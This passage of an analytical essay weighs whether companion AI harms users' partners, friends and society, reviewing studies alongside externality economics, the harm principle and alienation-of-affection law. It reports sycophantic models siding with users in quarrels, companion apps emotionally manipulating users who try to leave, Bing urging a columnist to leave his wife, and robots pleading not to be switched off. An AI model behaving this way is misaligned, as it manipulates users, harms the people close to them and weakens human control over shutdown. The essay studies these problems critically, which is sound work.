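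Bargaining is much harder for strangers. A woman whom a user will assault next year can't negotiate with him today, because neither of them knows it will happen. If millions of conversations make society slightly colder, each person's loss is too small to be worth a negotiation, and everyone would rather let somebody else pay for the remedy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a proposed "Coasean singularity", in which AI agents might transform searching and contracting. Such agents could help someone negotiate with the provider of a chatbot that she has found imitating her, but they would do little for people who don't know they are affected.

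### Losing customers, partners and friends

A pecuniary externality affects other people only through prices or competition. If companion AI draws customers away from dating apps, the apps lose money, but economists normally don't count the loss as a reason to intervene.

Pigou used the canals that railways put out of business to explain why losses to a competitor don't by themselves justify intervention. Suppose a canal charges £10 to carry a ton of coal at a cost of £6, so it earns £4. It would cut its price as far as £6 to keep the business, so a railway must charge less than £6 to win it. The customer then saves more than £4, which is more than the canal loses. Requiring railways to compensate canals would protect worse services from better ones.

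When a loss passes through a market, gains elsewhere don't always offset it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. The displaced workers spend less, which hurts other firms, and neither falling wages nor new competitors eliminate this effect in the model. A loss that passes through a market can therefore be a reason to intervene, but anyone arguing for intervention has to show why gains elsewhere don't make up for it.

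Dating is a harder case because it has no price that can fall. When one man gives up dating for a companion AI, the women who might have met him lose a prospect and the men who would have competed with him gain, but little changes overall. The same thing happens when a man marries, and people don't treat that as a reason to discourage marriage.

Departures could matter more if many men and women leave the dating market, because those who remain may take much longer to find anyone suitable, and nobody gains from the slower search. In *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026), a single person's decisions depend on which other people are still unmarried and what they earn. The model is not about AI, but this dependence is why a thinner market would harm the people still in it. An exception to the rule about pecuniary externalities therefore seems justified if departures make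 searching harder for both sexes, rather than shifting the odds from one to the other.

Feinberg would say that the remaining singles have suffered a setback but have not been wronged, since no one owes them a date. That is a good reason not to penalise people for leaving, but it doesn't rule out public money for clubs, dances or other places to meet. Pigou recommended subsidies as well as taxes, and subsidising places to meet would not imply that people owe others their company.

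Friends can become scarcer too. Some users interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) spent more and more time with their companions at the expense of friends. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) put a price on this sort of effect for social media, using experiments that gave college students real incentives to state their valuations truthfully. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, which gives figures from the working paper, TikTok users wanted $59 to deactivate their accounts if everyone else in their network stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Students without accounts would have paid $67 for the others to leave.

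The usual measure of consumer welfare uses only the first of these figures, so TikTok appears valuable. When the researchers included the effects on non-users, the estimate turned negative for both TikTok and Instagram. Much of the $59 seems to compensate users for being the only one to leave. The result may not apply to companion AI, because when someone talks privately to a chatbot, their friends aren't missing a shared conversation. The friends may still miss that person's company, though, and researchers could ask how much they would pay to regain that time together.

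Pigou also noticed that a new product can spoil people's enjoyment of an old one, as when a better motor car makes last year's model disappointing. He thought the effect was real but almost certainly too slight to justify holding back a new product. Similarly, some people interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) found that an AI that always validated them made disagreements with human partners harder to bear. Pigou's judgement may be too quick in this case, because a partner, unlike a car, can be hurt.

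### Does other people's distaste count as a cost?

A student might pay $67 to get her friends off TikTok because she misses their company or because she thinks the app is vulgar, and her answer doesn't distinguish the two. If economists add up whatever people would pay to stop something, a neighbour upset by the gay couple next door can outweigh them by being willing to pay more to stop their relationship than they would pay to continue it.

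Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) showed that the difficulty is not only about money. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel many people then considered obscene, and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even happier if Prude had to.

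| Option | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: Prude alone reads the book | Second | First |
| *b*: Lewd alone reads the book | Third | Second |
| *c*: Nobody reads the book | First | Third |

Under a minimal liberal principle, each man decides whether he himself reads. Options *a* and *c* differ only in whether Prude reads, and he prefers *c*, so *c* is better than *a*. Options *b* and *c* differ only in whether Lewd reads, and he prefers *b*, so *b* is better than *c*. Under the Pareto principle, if everybody prefers one option to another, it is better for society. Both men prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* is better than *b*.

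Society therefore prefers *c* to *a*, *a* to *b*, and *b* to *c*, so whichever option it chooses, another is better by one of the two principles. Sen proved that no method of social choice can satisfy both principles for every possible set of preferences.

One reply is that the two men could make a deal. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses whether the outcome is really illiberal. If Prude freely agrees to read the book so that Lewd won't, he is still exercising his freedom. This argument defends a deal the men actually make, but it doesn't justify an official ordering Prude to read because a calculation favours it. Even a voluntary deal would be awkward to enforce, because somebody would have to check that Prude was reading and Lewd was not.

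The paradox arises because each man cares about what the other does in private. A liberal economist can avoid it by refusing to count such preferences, but the Pareto principle doesn't specify which preferences to leave out. She needs a view about rights or self-regarding conduct, like Mill's or Feinberg's, to decide that. Economics can't replace the harm principle here because an economist needs something like it before she can add up preferences.

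The worked example raises the same question. Suppose only $10 of the partner's $25 is for lost time and attention, and the other $15 is for disgust at what the user types. If the disgust doesn't count, having no rule scores +$10 instead of −$5, and a ban would do more harm than good. But some of her distress may come from a broken promise of fidelity, which is harder to dismiss than a stranger's disapproval.

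### Costs to one's future self

An internality is a harm that people do to their future selves without taking it into account. A user who talks to an AI companion until two in the morning may regret it at work the next day. *My Boyfriend is AI* reports that the most common harm people described was emotional dependency or addiction, which appeared in 9.5% of posts. Some of that dependency may not be an internality, because users may have foreseen and accepted it.

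Internalities and externalities can justify the same tax, but for different reasons. If the user in the example overlooks $12 of later harm to himself, the service is worth $8 to him, not $20. A rule based on that $12 is paternalistic, though only softly so if he doesn't understand the risk. Adding the $12 to the partner's $25 and calling the total "social cost" would hide the paternalistic part of the case for the rule.

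The remedies differ too. A bedtime limit that the user sets for himself, and can switch off, may be enough for an internality, since he is the one who benefits. It does less for his partner, because he may know how his evenings harm her and carry on anyway. TikTok users who want everyone to leave needn't have an internality, since staying may be a sensible choice for each of them while the others stay.

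### What one person's disclosures reveal about others

When a woman tells a chatbot about her boyfriend's temper, she gives the provider information about him. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) studied a less direct version of this problem, in which one person's data help a company make predictions about people who resemble her.

Their simplest example has two users and a platform that buys data. The platform values full information about each user at 1. The first user values her privacy at only ½, so she sells. If the two users' data are almost perfectly correlated, the platform can infer nearly everything about the second user from the first user's data. The second user then has almost no privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But the platform can also learn about the first user from the second user's data, so the first user's price collapses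 too, and the platform gets both sets of data almost free.

Suppose the second user values her privacy at 3. The platform gains 2 and the users lose 3½ between them, for a net loss of 1½. Both users sold voluntarily and neither made a mistake, but the first user's sale imposed a cost on the second that no price reflected.

Acemoglu and colleagues also work out a case in which two users value privacy equally and the platform can get both to sell their data, even though the total losses exceed the gains. As the correlation between the users' data approaches 1, this happens even if each values her privacy almost four times as highly as the platform values the information. The low price of the data then makes it look as though people don't care about privacy. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

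A tax set separately for each person would solve the problem in theory, because it could block sales only by those whose data expose others too much. But the tax authority would have to know how everyone's data are related and how much everyone values privacy. A uniform tax requires less information, but it also stops harmless sales and is sure to help only where the market does more harm than good overall.

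Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose that a trusted intermediary process the data first. It would remove whatever the data reveal about people who chose not to share theirs, and keep what the data reveal about people who did. In their model, this is never worse than leaving the market alone or closing it. The difficulty is finding an intermediary that everybody can trust with the unprocessed data.

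The boyfriend's case doesn't fit this solution neatly. An intermediary can remove a statistical pattern, but it can't remove him from a story about a quarrel with him without making the story useless. A rule could instead let the provider use the story only to answer her, and not, for example, to build a profile of him. She could then still have the conversation, and he would lose much less from it.

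### Taxes, liability and design standards

The best remedy for one couple may work poorly when applied to every user. Suppose 100 people use the hypothetical companion service, and only some of them have partners. Users without partners impose no cost on anyone else, and all other figures stay the same.

| Rule | Total if 10 users have partners | Total if 50 users have partners |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1,750 | $750 |
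| Ban | $0 | $0 |
| Design change for everyone | $1,450 | $1,250 |
| Design change only for users with partners | $1,900 | $1,500 |

A design change for everyone is better than no rule only if more than 25 of the 100 users have partners. With fewer, it costs users more in total, at $5 each, than it saves the partners. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 72% of posts came from people who were single or didn't mention a human partner. The posts suggest that many users have no partner to neglect, but a regulator can't use them to determine how many.

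A uniform tax has the same problem, but worse. If every subscriber paid $25, the harm one partnered user causes, all 100 would cancel, because the service is worth only $20 to them. If each paid $2.50, the average harm per subscriber when ten have partners, none would change their behavior. Taxes work well for smoke because inspectors can measure it and a ton of smoke does roughly the same damage whoever emits it. Hours with a chatbot are a poor measure of harm, since a widower may spend long evenings with one without harming anyone. A tax on the more harmful version has one advantage over a compulsory redesign, because a user who would lose $40 from the redesign could pay the tax and keep the original.

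Liability makes the provider pay for harm after it happens, so nobody has to estimate the average harm in advance. Courts can choose between damages and injunctions, but they need a victim who knows about the harm and can prove what caused it. Liability therefore suits assault or unauthorised imitation better than neglect of a partner. It can also make providers too cautious, because they pay for bad spillovers and aren't rewarded for good ones. A provider that had to compensate every partner who suffered from bad advice might stop helping users to rehearse apologies. A partner who expects full compensation also has less reason to take easy steps to limit the harm herself, which Coase thought a good rule should encourage.

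Design standards make sense where a regulator knows of a cheap change that helps most of the people affected and nobody can reliably price the harm. Pigou himself accepted direct control where many people's decisions interact, as in town planning, because no tax on individual builders would produce a well-planned town. But a design standard gives everyone the same design, and the regulator may choose the wrong one.

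Requiring providers to offer the less demanding version as an optional setting could achieve nearly the result in the last row of the table. Couples who wanted it would switch it on, and single users would lose nothing. But a man who hides his AI companion from his wife is unlikely to use the setting for her sake. The case for a compulsory standard therefore depends on how many users have partners, how many of those partners don't know, and how much those partners lose.

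## What harm to other people has companion AI been shown to cause?

Researchers know very little about how much companion AI harms users' partners, because in nearly all the studies they surveyed only the users. A user can report spending fewer evenings with friends, but not how the friends felt about it. The best experiments on how AI affects people's treatment of each other used general-purpose chatbots rather than companions, and measured people's intentions rather than their behavior.

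### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The forum had also heard only the poster's side, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

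They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum thought they were wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

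| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who didn't. The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effect, about half a point on a seven-point scale for willingness to make amends. The effect appeared larger in participants' letters to the other person, where 75% of people who got non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of people who got sycophantic ones. A letter is closer to real behaviour than a rating, but this analysis was exploratory.

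The experiments had no neutral condition. Every participant heard from an AI that either approved or disapproved, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. People who complained to a loyal friend instead of an AI might be just as stubborn. Cheng and colleagues say they had trouble writing a neutral reply because participants often took neutrality as approval. Some participants in the third experiment may also have been right about their quarrel and owed the other person no apology.

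Still, a partner or colleague who deserves an apology is probably less likely to get one if the user has consulted a sycophantic AI. A law that makes chatbots disclose that they are AI, as California's does, would do little to help that person. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as strongly. Providers also have a reason not to fix the problem, because participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more willing to use the AI again.

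AI advice can also help relationships. About half the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), which looks at how people use AI to manage their dealings with others, saw little or no effect on their relationships. Others said AI had helped, including one man who came to understand what his parents had intended in a conflict, became more willing to talk to them and grew closer to his family. He found it useful to consider his parents' side, but in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The danger to third parties seems to come from how a model gives advice rather than from people asking for it.

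In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% of companion users said AI had been very or moderately helpful in talking about problems in their romantic or sexual relationships. The survey did not measure whether their partners agreed.

### Compared with what?

Knox and colleagues say that an AI companion harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed version. The experiments on sycophancy make only the second comparison, because every participant received a chatbot's reply. They can support a rule about how chatbots respond, but they can't show that people would treat each other better if chatbots gave no advice.

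A case for taking companions off the market needs a comparison between people who use them and people who don't. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, 155 people remained. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", a measure that covers a sense of belonging and satisfaction with the things people do together. They also gave similar answers about how their daily task had affected their relationships with family and friends.

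The only significant difference was that the Replika group had a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, averaging about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 for the word-game group, but this difference was gone by day 21. The stronger wish for company could have been good for participants' friends if it led participants to seek them out, or it could mean that Replika left participants wanting something it couldn't provide.

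This result is reassuring about light use, but not about the cases that worry people most. Ten minutes a day takes very little time away from other people, and the participants were paid volunteers rather than people who had sought out a companion. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only fairly large effects, of roughly half a standard deviation or more. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) It could easily have missed a smaller effect, which would still matter if millions of people use companions.

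Guingrich and Graziano found that people who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships. These were the users' own impressions, and their social-health scores showed no such pattern. Some participants also attributed minds to the word games they played, and those who did this more reported larger social effects from playing. Part of the link between seeing Replika as humanlike and reporting benefits may therefore come from the way some people answer questionnaires.

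*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The trial compared a text chatbot with two voice versions, one neutral and one designed to be engaging. It also compared personal conversations with impersonal and open-ended ones. The researchers measured participants' loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot.

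In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas (2026) of Harvard Business School counts this trial among the strongest studies behind the worry that companions replace human company, but points out that it had no group without AI. The trial can therefore show whether one version of a chatbot leaves people lonelier than another, but not whether either leaves them lonelier than having no chatbot would.

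De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who didn't use it. If they acted on that feeling of connection, their classmates benefited too.

### Time taken from other people

Three or six weeks may be too short for an AI companion to displace other people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person.

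Chatbot use was weakly linked to spending less time with other people. One standard deviation more use was associated with 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with others. The link was about as weak for people who used chatbots more for companionship or told them more about themselves.

Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. Heavy chatbot use may have reduced that time, or people who already spent little time with others may have used chatbots more. Two surveys of this kind can't establish the subtitle's claim that companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them, and the heaviest users were less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a correction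 can't recover the missing answers.

The study makes a good argument that chatbot use can take time away from third parties. If a woman spends an evening with a chatbot that she would otherwise have spent with her sister, and her sister wanted to see her, the sister loses that evening too. But some of the time spent with chatbots may have replaced television instead, and nobody asked users' friends and relatives whether they had lost time with them.

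There is better evidence that providers can make conversations last longer. De Freitas describes an audit of five large companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. Some companions accused the user of neglecting them, and one pretended to grab the user's wrist. In a test on the general public, such tactics significantly increased engagement. If companions take time away from users' partners and friends, providers could reduce that loss by removing these messages.

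De Freitas suggests that these tactics work by making people want to look after the companion. Someone who worries about a chatbot that claims to be lonely may have less concern left for her family. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction yet, but it would explain why even a user who isn't lonely might withdraw from other people.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined Reddit posts by 3,451 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. It compared these with posts from similar people who used general chatbots, voice assistants or no AI. The Replika users' language came to focus more on relationships, which might be good for their friends, but they also wrote more in ways that suggest loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

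Comparing people with their earlier selves and with similar people is a better design than a single survey, but it still has problems as evidence about third parties. Someone's first post about Replika may come months after they began using it, perhaps at a moment of crisis. Some of the extra language about relationships may also be about Replika itself.

### What users say about partners and friends

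Interviews can't show how common an effect is, but they can show how it comes about. They suggest that one person's use can be both good and bad for others. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a diary and interview study of 16 young adults, one woman stopped joining calls with her friends one summer so that she could spend her evenings texting her AI girlfriend. She called the companion "a trial run" for human relationships, and said it later gave her the confidence to approach people at college, where she made many good friends. A survey could have found her either withdrawn or more sociable, depending on whether she took it that summer or a few months later.

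Another participant grew up in a family where people lashed out when they were frustrated. She said her companion taught her to pause before acting on her anger, so she is now more patient with others. But she finds it harder to comfort people, because she has got used to receiving reassurance without giving any. A third said her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, who was "probably the biggest victim of that". She didn't think it was a big problem, but the study doesn't include the boyfriend's opinion.

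Several participants took their troubles to an AI to avoid burdening their friends. This may relieve a friend who has already heard about those troubles, but it may also deprive a closer friend of the chance to help. Partners can benefit too. One person interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* said that their relationship with a real partner improved after the AI had relieved some emotional stress.

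Some users give up on human relationships. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that 1.1% of the Reddit posts it analyzed explicitly described an AI companion as replacing a human relationship. Because this is a share of posts, not users, in one enthusiastic community, it is weak evidence about users in general. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 11% of companion users would rather talk to their AI than to friends or family, while 59% preferred friends or family. The users who prefer their AI haven't necessarily abandoned anyone, but they are a group in which researchers could look for people who might.

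More systematic evidence comes from *Secret Soulmates*, the survey by the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Half of those who regularly used an AI romantic companion wished their partner would behave more like it. Users also reported less stable relationships and worse communication with their partners than other respondents did.

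The report says in a heading that secret companions "decrease the stability" of relationships, but acknowledges in the text below that the survey can't establish whether the companion or the instability came first. The woman who learned to control her anger turned to her AI companion when her boyfriend was thinking of leaving her. If many users are like her, unstable relationships would be more common among users even if companions did no damage or helped a little.

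Secrecy is easier to interpret. In the Wheatley survey, 69% of users said it was somewhat or extremely important that their partner not learn the full extent of their use, presumably because they expected their partner to object. Lee and colleagues found more openness among 13 people who had volunteered to be interviewed about their AI relationships. Five had human partners, and only one of those five had not told a spouse.

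Whether secret use wrongs a partner depends partly on what the couple have promised each other. Vice's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners With AI* reports a survey of single people led by Amanda Gesselman of the Kinsey Institute. Nearly a third of them thought sexting with an AI was infidelity, while 72% objected to sexting with another human. If couples disagree as much as these singles do, some partners will feel betrayed by something the user thought was allowed. A rule that treated all such use as infidelity, or all of it as harmless fantasy, would then be wrong about many couples.

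### Asking the people affected

Studies rarely question users' partners, relatives or friends. The Wheatley report says there is almost no data on how couples deal with AI companions, and it surveyed only one member of each couple. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) asked only the users whether AI had caused them problems with other people. It concluded that emotional use of chatbots may improve social relationships, but the other people in those relationships might have answered differently.

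*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group that collects reports of mental harm linked to chatbots. Ninety accounts came from someone other than the user, including 40 from parents, siblings or children and 27 from partners. Most cases involved ChatGPT, and companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot. Clinicians who read the accounts found that 57% mentioned social isolation and 33% mentioned the breakdown of a relationship. Five accounts described harm to others.

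People wrote to the group because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots do harm. The researchers couldn't verify the accounts, and they say the study can't establish what caused the harm. The clinicians' agreement on which accounts described harm to others was also low, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

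The study suggests that the results depend on whom researchers ask. The share of accounts mentioning isolation differed by 54 percentage points between users and other people, and the share mentioning relationship breakdown differed by 29 points. The two groups described different cases, so these figures don't compare two views of the same relationship. Morrin and colleagues think that people with delusions may not recognise what is happening to them, but also that relatives may write mainly about the worst cases.

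Even this survey asked relatives only about the user. It asked whether the user had become isolated, and listed harms such as divorce, losing a job and losing custody of a child. A wife could report that her husband was in hospital, but the survey didn't ask whether she had given up work to look after their children.

Research on alcohol and gambling shows how to fill this gap. Alcohol researchers ask a random sample of adults whether someone else's drinking has affected them, who that person was and what happened. The answers can range from lost sleep to violence, and researchers can compare them with police, hospital and child-protection records. Gambling researchers ask partners about debts, lies and time away from home. This approach finds victims whom no drinker or gambler would mention, although a wife may still blame alcohol for problems the marriage would have had anyway.

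Another problem is that many people don't know their partner uses companion AI. A woman may notice that her husband has become distant but be unable to connect this to a chatbot. Researchers would need to recruit couples, question each person separately and match the answers, without revealing either person's secrets to the other. If they started before either person used a companion, they could also see whether the distance came before the chatbot.

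A randomised trial would be better still. A provider could turn off the messages that draw people back in the evening for a random half of a group of consenting users. Researchers could then ask every user's partner, without revealing which half the user was in, whether the couple had seen more of each other. This would measure how much the design change benefits the people it is meant to protect. It would also be fairly cheap, since the provider already controls the messages.

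### Separating findings from hypotheses

Knox and colleagues give the most systematic list of potentially harmful traits in AI companions. They sort the 18 traits by whether each mainly harms the user, the user's relationships with other people, or society. They drew the traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and they present the links from each trait to its effects as hypotheses for others to test.

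Five of the traits concern relationships with other people. A companion might act jealous of the user's friends, or work properly only when the user is alone with it. It might tolerate abuse, so that the user gets into the habit of being cruel, or accept a subordinate role that no human partner would. It might also be better company than people are. The interviews give some support to this last possibility. One young man said his AI girlfriend had left him wanting a human partner who was "a little more obedient", which fits the worry about subordination. But he knew the wish was unrealistic, and nobody has shown that he acts on it.

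Knox and colleagues also warn that society could be harmed if people become so protective of their AI companions that they refuse to shut down a dangerous one. They call this the "empathic shutdown problem". In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it begged them to. The result does not show that such pleas would work when other people's safety was at stake.

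The table lists the main claims about third parties and how strongly the evidence supports each one. "Shown" means that a randomised experiment supports the claim as worded, and "suggested" means that the evidence fits the claim but has other plausible explanations.

| Claim | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People whom an AI backs in a quarrel are less willing to make amends than people it criticises | Shown, for intentions only | Three experiments with general-purpose models |
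| Certain parting messages keep people talking to a companion for longer | Shown | A test on the general public |
| Ten minutes a day with a companion does large damage to relationships within three weeks | Unlikely | A trial of Replika against word games |
| Heavy use takes time from family and friends | Suggested | Two surveys a year apart, with time in company measured once |
| Companion use makes couples less stable | Suggested | One survey of users |
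| Practice or advice makes some users better friends and partners | Suggested | Interviews and a six-week student study |
| Users learn cruelty or dominance from a compliant companion | Hypothesis | A proposed mechanism |
| Widespread use weakens social ties in general | Hypothesis | An extrapolation from individual users |
| How much the average partner, child or friend gains or loses | Unknown | Few researchers have asked them |

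None of this shows that companion AI has harmed third parties on any known scale. Most of these studies could not have detected such harm, so they don't show that third parties are safe either. A regulator would most want the data missing from the last row. Until someone collects it, there is no real figure to replace the $25 a month that a partner lost in the worked example, which could be far too high or far too low.

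## Do these harms justify restricting adults' use of companion AI?

Nobody knows how much users' partners lose, but a regulator can still ask which harms would justify a restriction if they are real. Critics of companion AI allege five main harms. Users may deprive their families of time or money, treat people worse after getting flattering advice from an AI, or have an AI imitate a real person sexually without that person's consent. If users don't date, other people may have fewer potential partners, and fewer children may be born. Some people are also distressed just by knowing that relationships between people and AI exist.

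The table applies the harm principle, the law of nuisance and the economics of externalities to each alleged effect, assuming that it occurs. Most of these effects don't involve land, so the nuisance column ignores the law's land requirement and is based on how a judge would apply the rest. "Yes" means that the test gives a reason for some restriction, though other considerations may outweigh that reason.

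| Alleged harm | Harm principle | Nuisance, without the land | Externalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner or child loses time or money | Yes, if the user breaks a duty such as child support | No, because the use is ordinary | Yes, if a restriction saves the family more than it costs users |
| Someone is treated worse after flattering advice | Weakly, and only against the provider | No, unless the damage is substantial | Yes, if less flattery costs users little |
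| A real person is imitated sexually without consent | Yes | Yes, as a serious intrusion | Yes, though the cost is hard to measure |
| Fewer partners or births | No | No | Possibly, but subsidies fit better |
| Distress at knowing about it | No | No, if it happens out of sight | Only if such distaste counts as a cost |

Most of the disagreements arise because a loss counts under the harm principle and nuisance law only if people had some claim to what they lost, while economists count it either way.

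### Lost time and money

A man who spends the rent on an AI girlfriend breaks a duty to his family. Mill would let the state enforce that duty whatever the man had spent the money on, and divorce courts do much the same. *Virtual Infidelity* (2025), in the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology, gives the example of a Los Angeles venture capitalist who spent $2,700 a month on intimate conversations with an AI companion. In California, money that either spouse earns during a marriage generally belongs to both, so if a husband paid such a bill from his salary, $1,350 of it would be his wife's money. According to the article, the conversations aren't adultery, but a judge may treat heavy spending on them as a waste of marital property.

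A divorce lawyer in Washingtonian's *How AI Chatbots Are Wrecking Some Marriages Around DC* (2026) says that lawyers also use chats as evidence that a parent is inattentive or neglectful. She compares these cases to the marriages she saw strained by online games in the early 2010s. The comparison fits Mill's approach, because a child whose father ignores her is equally neglected whether he is playing World of Warcraft or talking to a chatbot. A custody judge can address the neglect without deciding whether AI romance is bad.

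An adult who loses only their partner's time has a weaker legal complaint. No one can get a court order requiring a spouse to spend evenings with them, although American law once came close to recognising a right to a spouse's company.

### The right to a spouse's affection

The claim of alienation of affection let a husband or wife sue an outsider who had deliberately turned the other spouse against the marriage. It protected "consortium", which covers companionship, affection, practical help and sex. Mississippi's highest court has also included the right "to eat at the same table". The outsider did not have to be a lover; for example, New Mexico first recognised the claim in 1923, when a woman sued her father-in-law.

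Thomson's opinion in *Butterworth v. Jackson* (2026) traces the claim to medieval England, where a master could recover damages from someone who enticed away his servant. The law treated a wife as a kind of servant, so her husband could sue too. Once married women in America gained the right to own property, courts had to abandon the claim or find another purpose for it. Many let wives sue as well and said the claim protected marriage.

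Indiana abolished the claim of alienation of affection in 1935 and most other states followed, partly because people were using the threat of a lawsuit for blackmail. New Mexico's Supreme Court abolished it unanimously in *Butterworth*. A man had sued his wife's boyfriend during the couple's divorce, and a lower court had ordered disclosure of all communications between her and the boyfriend. Chief Justice David Thomson objected that the claim treats affection as property and the departing spouse as a stolen object. It also makes judges investigate why a marriage failed, which no-fault divorce was meant to avoid. Thomson thought it made little sense to let people sue an outsider over the loss of a spouse's love when they can't sue the spouse for it.

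The Utah Legislature's *Alienation of Affection Amendments* (2026) will end alienation of affection claims in the state in May 2027. Only North Carolina, Mississippi, South Dakota and Hawaii will then allow them, according to *Only 4 States Still Have “Alienation of Affection” Laws* in Daily Citizen, which is published by the Christian group Focus on the Family.

A deserted spouse in one of these states might be able to sue an AI provider. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Alienation of Affections* points out that, in principle, the claim covers someone who persuades a person to divorce without having an affair with them. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife for it.

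In North Carolina, a spouse cannot sue a company for interfering in a marriage, because the North Carolina General Assembly's *Procedures in causes of action for alienation of affection and criminal conversation* (2009) allows these suits against "a natural person only". Mississippi is more open to suits against companies. In a 2006 case, *Children's Medical Group, P.A. v. Robert Phillips* (FindLaw), a man sued the clinic where his wife had an affair with a doctor. The state's highest court held that the clinic was not responsible for the doctor's affair, because the affair did not further the clinic's business. But the court let the man try to prove that the clinic itself had directly and intentionally interfered with his marriage.

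A provider that sells a companion to a married man would probably win under that standard, because it does not intend to harm his marriage. A provider that trained its companions to disparage users' spouses, because this kept people subscribing, would be more likely to lose. Unlike the doctor's affair, the companion's conversation is part of the company's business.

Some of Thomson's objections would still apply to a lawsuit against a companion AI company. The husband chose to leave, and proving why would mean reading his chats in court. But suing a lover also punishes someone for their own intimate life, which suing a company would not do.

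Children have never had much success with this claim. In *Charles Ronald Brent v. Vennit B. Mathis, II* (2014), Mississippi's highest court held that two children could not sue the man who had an affair with their mother. Coleman's opinion for the court quotes Hawaii's judges, who wrote that a child has a right to the care and love of both parents but still refused such a claim because they worried about a flood of lawsuits and damages that no jury could calculate. Coleman added that divorced parents would use their children as pawns. Courts can protect a neglected child more directly through custody and child-protection law.

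Economists may therefore count the time that companion AI takes from families as a loss, even when it is not a wrong under the harm principle. The history of alienation of affection is a reason not to give spouses a right to each other's attention, since judges tried this and found that they had to examine whole marriages in court. A rule against the evening messages that draw users back would not require courts to do that. A strict follower of Feinberg would still ask whom those messages wrong. If the messages work by manipulation, they most likely wrong the user, so the rule would primarily protect users, though it would also help their families.

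### Flattering advice

A man who has shouted at his sister asks his AI companion whether he went too far. It tells him he was standing up for himself, and he doesn't apologise. His sister may well be worse off, and experiments on sycophancy suggest that such replies can at least weaken people's intentions to make amends. But the law doesn't force anybody to apologise, and it would be strange to punish the man for asking.

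The case against the provider is stronger, because the provider contributed to the outcome and earns money from users who like being flattered. Feinberg would let the state consider an influence that works through somebody else's free choice, but he excludes trivial harms, and the sister's loss is probably trivial in his sense. A judge in a nuisance case would reach the same result by asking whether an ordinary person would find the interference substantial.

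Economists apply no such threshold. If flattery did 10 cents' worth of damage in each of 100 million conversations, they would count $10 million in harm and compare it with the cost of making the model more candid. Because these losses fall on different people and each stays small, they are not an accumulative harm like smog.

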